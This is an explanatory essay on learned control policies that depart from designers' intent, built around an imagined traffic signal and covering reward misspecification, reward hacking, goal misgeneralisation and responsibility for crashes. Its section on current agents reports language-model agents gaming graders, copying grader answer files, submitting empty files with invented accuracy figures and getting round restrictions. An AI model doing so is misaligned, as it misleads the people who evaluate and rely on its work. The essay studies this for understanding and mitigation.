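# Learned control policies that depart from their designers' intent, and responsibility for the accidents they cause

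## How a learned controller works and who is involved in it

Reinforcement learning is a method of building a controller by trial and error. Engineers write a formula that scores the controller's results, rather than specifying what it should do in each situation. A training program then adjusts the controller over a very large number of attempts until its scores are high. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker, and researchers have applied it to robots, ride-hailing dispatch and traffic lights.

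Nobody writes a learned controller's behaviour directly, so it can differ from what the designers intended. When the controller runs physical equipment, that difference can injure people, and it is then unclear who should be held responsible for behaviour that nobody explicitly chose.

### A signal that raises the crash rate

Suppose a city buys a traffic-signal controller whose makers trained it to minimise waiting time. The queues shrink, as promised. A year later, the city's road-safety staff find that crashes at the junctions with the new controller have increased by more than chance can explain. The likely cause, based on the signal logs, is that greens have become short and irregular, because the controller ends each one as soon as doing so would save waiting time. Drivers can no longer predict when the light will change. Some brake hard at yellow and the car behind runs into them,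 while others keep going and enter the junction on red.

In this thought experiment, the city is invented and the link between irregular green lights and crashes is assumed. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) knew of no real deployments when they wrote *The Real Deal*, a review of the obstacles to using learned signal control on real streets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) still lists several challenges to overcome before such controllers are ready for use. One of them, which *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) puts first, is that a controller must perform well under traffic demand it never encountered in training. Determining whether learned signal timing makes real roads more dangerous would require evidence that a thought experiment can't provide.

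The story is useful because the obvious explanations don't apply. No component broke, and nobody meant any harm. The controller did well at the task its makers trained it for and never gave a green light to two streams of traffic whose paths cross.

### How the controller learns its timing

A learned controller works in short steps of, say, five seconds. Chen and colleagues describe the usual scheme, called a Markov decision process. At the start of each step the controller receives a *state*, a list of numbers describing the junction, such as how many cars are in each lane and which lights are green. It then takes an *action*, such as holding the current green for another step or switching to a different phase (a set of compatible movements that get green together). The traffic responds, partly by chance, and a new state follows. The controller also receives a *reward*, a single number that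 grades the step. In the example the reward is minus the number of cars standing still, so twelve waiting cars score −12. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training is a search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

The words "over time" matter, because the best choice for the next five seconds may be a bad one for the next minute. Counted from step $t$, the total that training tries to maximise is

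$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Discounting also helps the sum converge, as *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a car waiting now counts in full, one waiting ten steps from now counts about a third as much, and one waiting fifty steps from now counts about 0.5% as much.

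Suppose the controller can hold the main road's green or switch to the side street. If it holds, four cars wait on the side street in each of three steps, and then the junction clears. If it switches, six cars wait in the first step, two in the second, and none after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding scores −(4 + 3.6 + 3.24) = −10.84 and switching scores −(6 + 1.8) = −7.8. A controller that looked only one step ahead would hold, since four waiting cars are better than six, but one that maximised the discounted sum would switch.

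Because traffic is uncertain, training maximises the average of this sum over the possible outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a case of the maximum expected utility principle, the rule of choosing the option with the best probability-weighted outcome. The average covers only what the reward measures. The example's reward doesn't include crashes, so a timing plan that causes ten more a year is penalised only for any queues they create.

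One common way to find a good policy is to estimate, for every state $s$ and action $a$, a quantity known as the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state ($s'$), averaged over the states that might come next. The estimates begin as guesses. After each action, the training program compares its estimate with the reward received plus its estimate for the new state, and moves the old estimate a little towards that sum. The controller must sometimes try an action that doesn't look best, because otherwise the program would never find out if it was better. Once the estimates settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value.

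Early systems kept these estimates in a table, but this quickly becomes impractical. A junction with eight lanes, each holding 0 to 20 cars, has about 38 billion possible states. Newer systems use a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, which gives an estimate for any state, including ones that never came up in training. The signal's timing is then stored only in those numbers.

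Training mostly takes place in a traffic simulator, since learning by trial and error at a live junction would be slow, expensive and dangerous. *Simulation and Optimization of Traffic in a City*, by Wiering, Vreeken and colleagues, describes an early example that closely resembles the imagined controller. The system assigned a penalty of 1 for every time step a car had to wait, used a discount factor of 0.9, and learned by keeping counts of what happened to cars at each position. It estimated how much waiting a green light would save each waiting car, then chose the combination of green lights with the largest total saving. On a simulated street grid, the average wait per trip was 7.40 time steps, against 8.46 for the best hand-designed controller. The average fell to 6.46 when the simulated drivers also used the learned waiting times to choose their routes.

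Two details of that experiment bear on the imagined city. First, the controller learned a behaviour that nobody had programmed. A simple rule that always gives green to the largest number of cars would leave a single car on a side street waiting for ever if ten cars kept arriving on the main road. Under the learned controller, the lone car's estimated saving grew as it waited, until it got its turn. Wiering and colleagues describe this as an effect of the learning and "not designed ad-hoc". This surprise was welcome, but nothing in the learning process screens out unwelcome ones. Second, the simulated cars stopped for every red light and for every car in front, and the controller considered only combinations of greens in which moving cars could not cross. Signal timing could not cause collisions under those rules, so training in such a simulator could never have revealed the city's problem,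 whatever the reward.

### The contrast with a timing plan that somebody wrote

Traffic engineers have older ways of running a signal. Under fixed-time control, an engineer studies past traffic and writes a plan that sets the seconds of green and yellow for each road, perhaps with a different plan for the evening rush. Under actuated control, detectors in the road extend or end a green according to rules an engineer wrote. Adaptive control keeps recalculating the timing from observed or predicted traffic, and reinforcement learning is one way to do this.

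If a fixed-time signal causes crashes because its yellow is too short, an investigator can find the line in the plan that sets it to three seconds instead of four. Someone entered that value, and the investigator can ask why. The same is true of a bad rule in an actuated controller. Actuated control is the fairer comparison for learned signals because it is the prevailing practice, but researchers have too often compared learned signals only with fixed-time plans.

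With the learned controller, the investigator can still see from the logs what the detectors reported and which light the controller chose, and an engineer can feed the same state back into the network and get the same choice. Nobody wrote code to produce short, irregular greens, but people did write the reward, the list of permitted actions, the discount factor and the simulator's rules for how cars behave. Much of the disagreement over responsibility is about whether writing these is enough to make someone answerable for the timing that resulted.

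### What the designers wanted, what the reward measures, what the policy does

People who talk about such a controller's "goal" tend to run together three things that an investigator would find in three different places.

The intended objective is what the designers wanted the controller to achieve. In the example, they wanted traffic to move faster without making anyone less safe. The safety requirement may not be written down anywhere, because everyone took it for granted. The reward is a formula in the training code that counts waiting cars. The learned policy is what the network does at the junction, which shows up in the signal logs and eventually in the crash records.

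A *departure from intent* is any difference between the policy's behaviour and the intended objective, whatever the cause. It can arise in two ways. The reward may fail to capture what the designers wanted, as it does here by leaving out safety. Or the reward may be sound, but the policy may still fail in real traffic because it learned something in training that held only in the simulator. A rough first test is to score the policy's real-world behaviour with the original reward. If the score is high while crashes increase, the reward is suspect. If the score has also dropped, the problem is more likely to be in training or a change of conditions.

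Many learned signal controllers, like the one in the example, are rewarded for how well traffic flows. Chen and colleagues cite a systematic survey of 26 years of research, in which 30 per cent of learned signal controllers drew their reward from queue lengths, 13 per cent from vehicle delay, 9 per cent from waiting time, 6 per cent from vehicle counts and 4 per cent from throughput.

### Who takes part

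Several parties had a hand in the city's signal, and each decided something different.

- The designers chose the reward, the state, the permitted actions and the simulator, and they judged when training had gone on long enough.
- The manufacturer decided that the trained controller was fit to sell, which tests it had to pass first, and what to tell the buyer about its limits.
- The city, as operator, chose to buy it and picked the junctions. It could also have set limits on the timing, such as a minimum green, and it decided how closely to watch the crash records and when to switch the system off.
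- The regulator set the standards that any signal must meet, and decided whether a learned controller needed approval of its own.
- Road users decided how fast to approach and whether to stop at yellow. They had the least information of anyone, and most of them did not know that the signal had changed.

The designers may work for the manufacturer, or a city may hire its own and write its own reward. Many other people and organizations can also be involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe a single automated car that involves a driver, a carmaker, a supplier of digital systems, another firm that provides the machine learning, other drivers whose trips supplied data, and separate agencies for standards, traffic and licences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) also includes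 technicians, managers, resellers and policy makers among the people whose combined mistakes can cause a computer-related accident.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

Which of these parties is responsible for the crashes depends on what "responsible" means. In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility. Four everyday senses matter most for an accident.

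Someone *causes* a crash if they do something that contributes to it. They are *to blame* for it, or culpable, if they deserve reproach for a wrong because of what they intended, knew or controlled. They have to *explain* it if they owe other people an account of what they did and why. They have to *pay* for it if they owe the victims compensation, which some areas of law require even without fault.

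Philosophers disagree about which of these kinds of responsibility matters most. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that the capacity to give an account of oneself is the basic kind, and that Hart gave too much weight to the consequences for the wrongdoer. Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, worries that people looking for someone liable tend to stop once they have found one person, so no one else is held responsible. A duty to explain, in contrast, can fall on everyone connected with the outcome.

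In the imagined city, the four senses of responsibility can easily apply to different parties. A driver who ran a red light helped to cause a crash and may deserve some blame for it, and the designers' reward helped to cause the same crash. The head of the traffic department has to explain the crash figures to the council even if she did everything a careful official would do. The manufacturer may have to pay under a rule that applies whether or not it was careless. The policy itself is only one of the causes, at least according to most philosophers, who deny that present computer systems can bear moral responsibility.

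"Nobody is responsible for what the signal did" could mean four different things, and some are much harder to defend than others. The best-known version is that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, this is primarily a claim about blame. Someone could accept it fully and still expect the city to explain its actions and the manufacturer to compensate the injured.

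## When the reward leaves out something the designers wanted

A reward is *misspecified* if it omits or distorts part of the intended objective, as the imagined signal's reward does by leaving out crashes. A policy can then score highly and still produce bad results. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines misspecification by the outcome, as a reward whose resulting policy fails to meet the user's expectations. By that standard, an omission matters only if the controller's choices affect the missing quantity. If every timing plan open to the signal had the same crash rate, a reward that ignored crashes would do no harm. (Goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy trained on a sound reward pursues a different goal in new conditions, has other causes.)

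### Two returns for one policy

Suppose someone could write down the whole intended objective as a reward, $R$. This is the *true reward*. The formula in the training code is the *proxy reward*, $\tilde R$. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the following formula for the return of a policy $\pi$, here written out once for each reward:

$$J(\pi,R)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]$$

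$$J(\pi,\tilde R)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \tilde R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]$$

The sum is a discounted total, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages it over everything that might happen while the policy runs. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the total into a typical score per step, so a junction with twelve waiting cars at every step has a return of −12. Both lines describe the same policy in the same traffic, but training uses only the proxy return, which it is designed to maximise.

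Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Almost no proxy meets this condition if the controller may use any policy, including partly random ones. A return is an average of rewards, weighted by how often the policy meets each situation, so any shift in those weights changes both returns linearly. Some shift will then raise the proxy return and lower the true one, unless the proxy is the true reward on another scale or a constant reward, which is useless for training. Skalse and colleagues also show that non-trivial unhackable pairs of proxy and true rewards always exist when the controller must choose from a finite list of policies.

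A test that nearly every reward fails is little help in deciding which rewards to worry about. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore add a point of comparison, the *base policy*. For the city, this could be the signal it already has. They require the proxy to track the true reward while the base policy is running:

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]>0$$

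This is an ordinary correlation, with $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ as the standard deviations of the two rewards. *Reward hacking* then occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

The proxy is *hackable* if a policy with the highest possible proxy return has this defect.

The correlation condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable stand-ins, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The inequality excludes policies that are merely disappointing. A drawback is that the result then depends on how good the old signal was. If that signal was dangerous, a learned policy could fall far short of what the designers wanted and still not qualify as reward hacking, which is a narrower idea than departure from intent.

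### What a crash weight commits the designer to

Suppose training could produce two policies for the junction. Policy A gives a mean delay of 40 seconds per vehicle and 2.0 crashes a year. Policy B gives 32 seconds and 2.6 crashes. If the reward counts only delay, A scores −40 and B scores −32, so training selects B.

If each yearly crash is penalized as $w$ seconds of delay, A scores $-(40+2.0w)$ and B scores $-(32+2.6w)$. B saves 8 seconds but has 0.6 more crashes a year, so A scores higher only if $0.6w>8$, or $w$ is above about 13.3. For example, B scores higher at $w=10$ (−58 to −60), and A scores higher at $w=20$ (−80 to −84).

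The weight on crashes sets how much delay counts as equal to one crash, and leaving crashes out of the reward sets that amount to zero. The weight is easier to judge in hours or dollars. If the junction handles 20,000 vehicles a day, 13.3 extra seconds for each adds up to about 27,000 hours a year, so a designer who picks that weight is treating one crash as equal to 27,000 hours of waiting. If an hour of a driver's time is worth $15, that is about $400,000 a crash. At a junction with twice the traffic, the same weight implies twice that amount, which few designers would intend. The single weight also treats a crash that dents a bumper the same as one that kills a pedestrian, unless the designer adds separate penalties by severity.

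Even a weight of 20 doesn't guarantee that crashes stay at 2.0 a year, because a policy C with 25 seconds of delay and 2.7 crashes would score −79 and beat A. A designer who finds that unacceptable could limit crashes instead, as the designers of safety-constrained signals do. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this only shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. That seems right, although a city council would probably find it easier to agree on "no more crashes than now" than on a weight for crashes.

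Rare events cause problems even when everyone agrees how heavily to weight them. A signal that decides every five seconds makes about 6.3 million decisions a year, and the difference between A and B is one extra crash in roughly 10 million decisions. In a reward where an ordinary step scores −12, a step with a crash would have to score about −19 million to match a weight of 13.3. Training would almost never include such a step, even in a simulator that modelled crashes. A practical designer would probably penalise something more frequent, such as hard braking, which is another proxy.

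The price also determines whether B is reward hacking. If A is the signal the city had before and the city's true price is 20, B has a lower true return than A and is reward hacking. If the true price is 10, B is an improvement. Two officials who agree on every fact about the junction could still disagree about whether the controller had gone wrong, because they might set different prices.

### The car that stopped on the ramp

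The example depends on the assumption that training will find the bad policy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often that happens. They used four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars in highway traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards of three types for these tasks.

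- *Misweighting* (four proxies) measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, for instance by penalising lane changes too little.
- *Ontological* misspecification (four proxies) uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- *Scope* misspecification (one proxy) measures over too small an area, such as speed near the merge only.

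Pan and colleagues trained agents on each of nine proxy rewards and scored them on the true reward, varying the size of the neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. On five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, the fall was sudden, and they call such a sudden change a *phase transition*.

The clearest case involves cars merging onto a highway from an on-ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge the cars they controlled, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop those cars on the ramp so that they never merged.

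Suppose a policy is rewarded for the average speed of twenty cars, one of which is waiting to merge. If that car merges, all twenty travel at 25 metres per second. If it stays put, the other nineteen travel at 28 and the average rises to 26.6. The policy therefore scores higher on the proxy by keeping the car stopped, even though the people in it never get to work. A small network may be unable to represent or find this policy, so a test on a small network might not have revealed the problem with the proxy.

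Pan and colleagues also saw the true reward fall when they changed things other than network size. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. In Riverraid, the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. This looked harmless when they varied network size, but longer training on the proxy eventually reduced the true reward.

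Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward and found it positive in most cases, including cases where the true reward collapsed. The average-speed proxy was the exception, with a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues, however, found a clear positive correlation for average speed when all the cars drove roughly as people do. Both results can hold because the correlation depends on which situations the policy creates. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so ordinary traffic doesn't show how well average speed tracks the true reward when a car does.

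The researchers in these experiments choose which reward counts as the "true" one. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient short of money, so they made cost the true reward and health risk the proxy. The larger networks failed by giving more insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy that favours low cost. Which version is misspecified depends on what someone wanted from the treatment, and that can't be determined from the simulator.

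Sudden falls make it hard to monitor such a system by watching trends. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The results ranged from 45 to 89 per cent, and every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

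These experiments are good evidence that plausible proxy rewards can fail badly and without much warning. They are weaker evidence about how often such rewards fail in practice, because the researchers chose the faults themselves, tested only in simulation, and found that four of the nine proxies did no damage when the networks grew.

### Keeping the policy close to a trusted one

If the bad policies are the ones that create unfamiliar situations, one remedy is to penalise unfamiliarity. Laidlaw and colleagues train on the proxy minus a penalty:

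$$\text{maximise}\quad J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ is the *occupancy measure*, which is how often each combination of state and action occurs under the policy. The $\chi^2$ term measures how far $\mu_\pi$ differs from the base policy's occupancy measure, and it grows steeply when the new policy spends time in situations the base policy rarely reached. The penalty disappears when the correlation is perfect ($\rho=1$).

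Comparing situations works better than comparing actions alone because small differences in action accumulate. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the base policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A traffic signal that ended every green two seconds early might also pass a comparison of actions.

The results below are true rewards, so numbers closer to zero are better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

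| Simulated task | Base policy | Trained on proxy only | Proxy with best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In traffic, training on the proxy alone gave a result about 25 times as bad as human-like driving. Adding the penalty made the result better than human-like driving and achieved about 84 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the epidemic, the penalty achieved only about a fifth of the corresponding improvement.

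These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they are for the penalty strength that worked best, which a designer can't find directly without the true reward. The formula for $\lambda$ doesn't solve this, since $\rho$ also depends on the true reward. The theorem behind the method provides a way to avoid doing worse than the base policy, but doesn't guarantee any improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses feedback to correct the proxy itself. It proves, under its own assumptions, that the repaired reward is not hackable by the same definition.

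### How often current agents exploit their rewards

Most recent measurements come from language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads a task, then runs commands and edits files to complete it. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning, often rewarding them for passing hidden software tests. The developers want working code and use passing the tests as a proxy for it.

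Published exploit rates vary widely, depending on what counts as an exploit, how easy one is to find, and whether they are counted per task, session or response. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling these rates.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step data and programming jobs that they could do honestly but that also offered shortcuts. In one job, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain entries from a large log. It found a file of precomputed answers intended for the grader and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the script that checks submissions, which never opens the prediction model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

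The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. This suggests that reinforcement learning caused the difference, although the two models' later training differed in other ways too. Rates rose for all 13 models when Thaman made the honest solution harder and left the shortcuts unchanged. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0 to 1.8 per cent, although Sonnet's increase was too small to be significant by itself.

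Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution, so that a program could detect their use with certainty. Averaged over the types of exploit, the share of sessions in which a model used one was 17.2 per cent across the 12 models, ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Each session had three games and counted if the model used an exploit in any of them, so these rates are higher than per-game rates would be.

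Newer models still have this problem. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed every trace of the answers from 20 difficult tasks taken from large software projects, then ran current coding models on them. Nearly every model still searched for the answers at some point, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some of the commands Gui counts as searching could be innocent, such as listing installed libraries, so the study is better evidence that the behaviour is widespread than of exactly how often it occurs.

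METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same standard setup (METR, 2026). METR was trying to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, the model can complete in half its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts discarded, and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement, so the cheating leaves both evaluators and designers unsure how capable the model is.

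The rate can look tiny in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get round restrictions, or occasionally to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses inside the company. This is a developer's figure for its own product, and most of the tasks behind those responses presumably offered no easy shortcut, whereas researchers build or select test tasks to draw exploits out.

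Mitigations reduce exploits, often substantially. When Thaman restricted file access, protected the grading code and checked each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with no significant loss in task success. Instructions are less effective. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding exploits lowered the rate for every model they tested this way, but not to zero. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, such an instruction cut the rate on coding problems with no honest solution from 37.5 to 20 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, but only from 45 to 37.5 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

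None of these rates applies directly to a traffic signal, which has no answer file to copy and only a few permitted actions. The more useful finding for the imagined city is that exploitation increases when the task is hard to do as intended and drops sharply when someone removes the loophole. But someone has to notice the loophole first, and a link between irregular green lights and rear-end crashes may be harder to notice than a grader's answer file.

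### Coding bugs, random errors and misuse

A misspecified reward is easy to confuse with other kinds of failure, and the differences matter later for deciding who did something wrong.

A program with a *coding bug* fails to do what its programmer meant it to do. If someone typed a plus where the penalty for waiting needed a minus, the controller would learn to create queues, and a colleague could find the mistake by comparing the code with the design document. The code in the city's controller, however, computes exactly the formula in the document. The two problems can also occur together. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and some agents learned to exploit a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running. METR's definition of cheating also includes exploiting bugs in the test environment.

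*Random error* is unrelated to the score. A faulty detector might make the signal cut a green light short now and then, which would sometimes reduce waiting time and sometimes increase it. A policy that exploits its reward instead repeats the behavior that raises its score whenever the situation recurs. Roth and colleagues found that a model that had once used the hidden solution in the word-guessing game Wordle almost always used it again in later games. More training tends to remove errors that reduce reward, but it can make the exploitation of a faulty reward worse, as it did in Riverraid.

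*Misuse* requires a person who wants the bad result or knowingly uses the system for an improper purpose. A hacker who reprogrammed the signals to cause collisions would be misusing them, and so would an official who secretly gave his own street longer green lights. Anthropic assesses malicious use of its models separately from the models' own attempts to get around restrictions, which it describes as aimed at completing the user's task. Likewise, everyone in the imagined city wanted shorter queues, and nobody wanted crashes. The case is harder if the designers sold the controller knowing that its reward ignored crashes. That still isn't misuse, since they didn't want the crashes, but they could not claim to be surprised by them.

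## When the reward is right but the behaviour is not

Even if the designers correct the reward so that it counts everyone's waiting time and penalises crashes by an amount the city has agreed to, the traffic signal can still depart from what they intended. Training may have produced a policy that optimises something that was only correlated with the reward in the simulator. The street may change after the policy is fixed. Or the manufacturer may let the policy keep learning after installation, so that the version in use is one nobody has tested.

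### The coin at the end of the level

In *goal misgeneralisation*, unlike plain failure, the policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its reward specified. "Goal" here is shorthand for the reward that best describes the policy's behaviour, and doesn't imply that the network wants anything.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the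 obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran straight past the coin.

During training, "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the end wall" all earned the same reward, so the score could not favour one over the others. To test whether the character was heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall it could pass through, and it carried on through all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the training program that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that controlled the character.

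A success rate can hide this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude program that only moves right and jumps got it in 55.50 per cent, so the trained agent was mostly picking up coins that happened to lie in its way.

A low score isn't enough to show goal misgeneralisation either, because a policy that flails about also scores badly. Langosco and colleagues therefore ask which of two explanations makes the observed behaviour $\tau$ more probable:

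$$\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\;>\;\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left side averages over goals $R$ that a competent policy might pursue. The right side averages over rules $d$ that aren't optimised for anything, and $\eta$ is each candidate's initial weight. A policy has misgeneralised if its reward is low and the left side is larger. In a small grid world, this test put the probability of goal-directed behaviour at 99.99 per cent for a path to the goal's old location, and at 6.7 per cent for a path that wandered. Langosco and colleagues concede that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments. At a junction, an investigator would have to use a rougher test, such as checking which simple goal best fits the logged timings.

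A traffic signal could misgeneralise because of a coincidence in its training data. Suppose the main road was busier than the side street on every simulated day. A policy that serves whichever road has more people waiting would then earn about the same reward as one that always favours the main road. If the city later closes a bridge and traffic moves to the side street, the policy that favours the main road will keep giving it long, well-timed greens for a handful of cars. The side-street queue will grow, and some drivers will lose patience and run the red light.

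### How much variety training needs

Breaking the coincidence during training often helps, sometimes with little effort. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent did much better at pursuing it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to go for coins anywhere. But the training data has to vary in the right way. CoinRun's 100,000 levels already differed in layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise argues that more data helps current robot policies only if it adds the relevant variation.

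Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few revealing cases may not be enough. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which the intended goal and the substitute call for different behaviour, and scale the return so that it always lies between 0 and 1. A policy that does perfectly everywhere else and gets nothing in those situations still satisfies

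$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{train}}(\pi',R)-\alpha$$

Training never reaches the exact maximum. If it stops within 0.02 of the best possible return, and the simulator closes the bridge on one day in a hundred, a policy that always favours the main road can meet that threshold. If the bridge is closed on 90 per cent of days after training, and the policy falls more than 0.5 short of the best possible return on each of those days, its average shortfall exceeds 0.45. The theorem shows only that training *can* end with such a policy. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

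In their maze experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of three tasks until the right and wrong goals required different behaviour in about 10 per cent of the training levels. In the third task, 1 per cent was enough. These results and the 2 per cent in CoinRun suggest that no fixed share is safe for every task.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success training on *regret*, the gap between the policy's return and the best return possible in the same situation. A program looks for situations with a large gap and gives the policy more practice in them. This makes rare bridge closures common in training, because a policy that favours an empty road has high regret there. In one maze task, every regret-based method they tried worked when 1 per cent of levels were revealing, while ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. But in the most complex task, one such method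 did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of the best possible return were poor. The approach also needs a simulator that can produce bridge closures and a reward that is still right when they occur.

Designers cannot easily predict which substitute a policy will learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal's colour, in 89 per cent of 102 trials. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although both teams used the same training algorithm and broadly similar networks.

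The agents' choices were largely predictable. For agents trained without distracting objects, Brown and Young gave each object a single score and correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back. They also predicted much of an agent's behaviour from its training history, after fitting their model to the choices of many other agents. A manufacturer with one signal policy wouldn't have that data. They tested only mazes and trained each agent only once.

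### A fixed policy in a changing street

A policy can learn the right goal for its training conditions and still fail because of *distribution shift*, where the situations it meets no longer resemble the ones it trained on. If the failure appears or grows after installation, it is also a form of drift.

According to Chen and colleagues, most simulations for learned signals assume that all cars are the same size and have the same free-flow speed. If the city later starts a bus route, a green that was long enough for eight cars may end just as a slow bus reaches the stop line, and the driver behind may not expect the bus to brake. Signals that coordinate with their neighbours also depend on messages that can arrive late or not at all.

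A failed detector is harder to spot. Suppose six cars are waiting to turn left and ten are waiting elsewhere, but the left-turn detector is stuck at zero. The policy gives the left-turn lane no green, which would be sensible if the lane were empty. The reward should be −16, but if the controller computes it from the same detectors, the log shows −10, and this overstatement grows as more cars join the left-turn queue.

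Drivers can also change their behaviour in response to the signal. Regular users may learn that the green tends to end early and start speeding up as they approach. Traffic is then faster than it was in training, and a signal change that used to be safe may force someone to brake hard. Adaptation can also help. In Wiering's simulation, waits fell once drivers chose routes using the controller's own estimates. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) notes that clearing one junction faster can increase the pressure of arrivals at the next.

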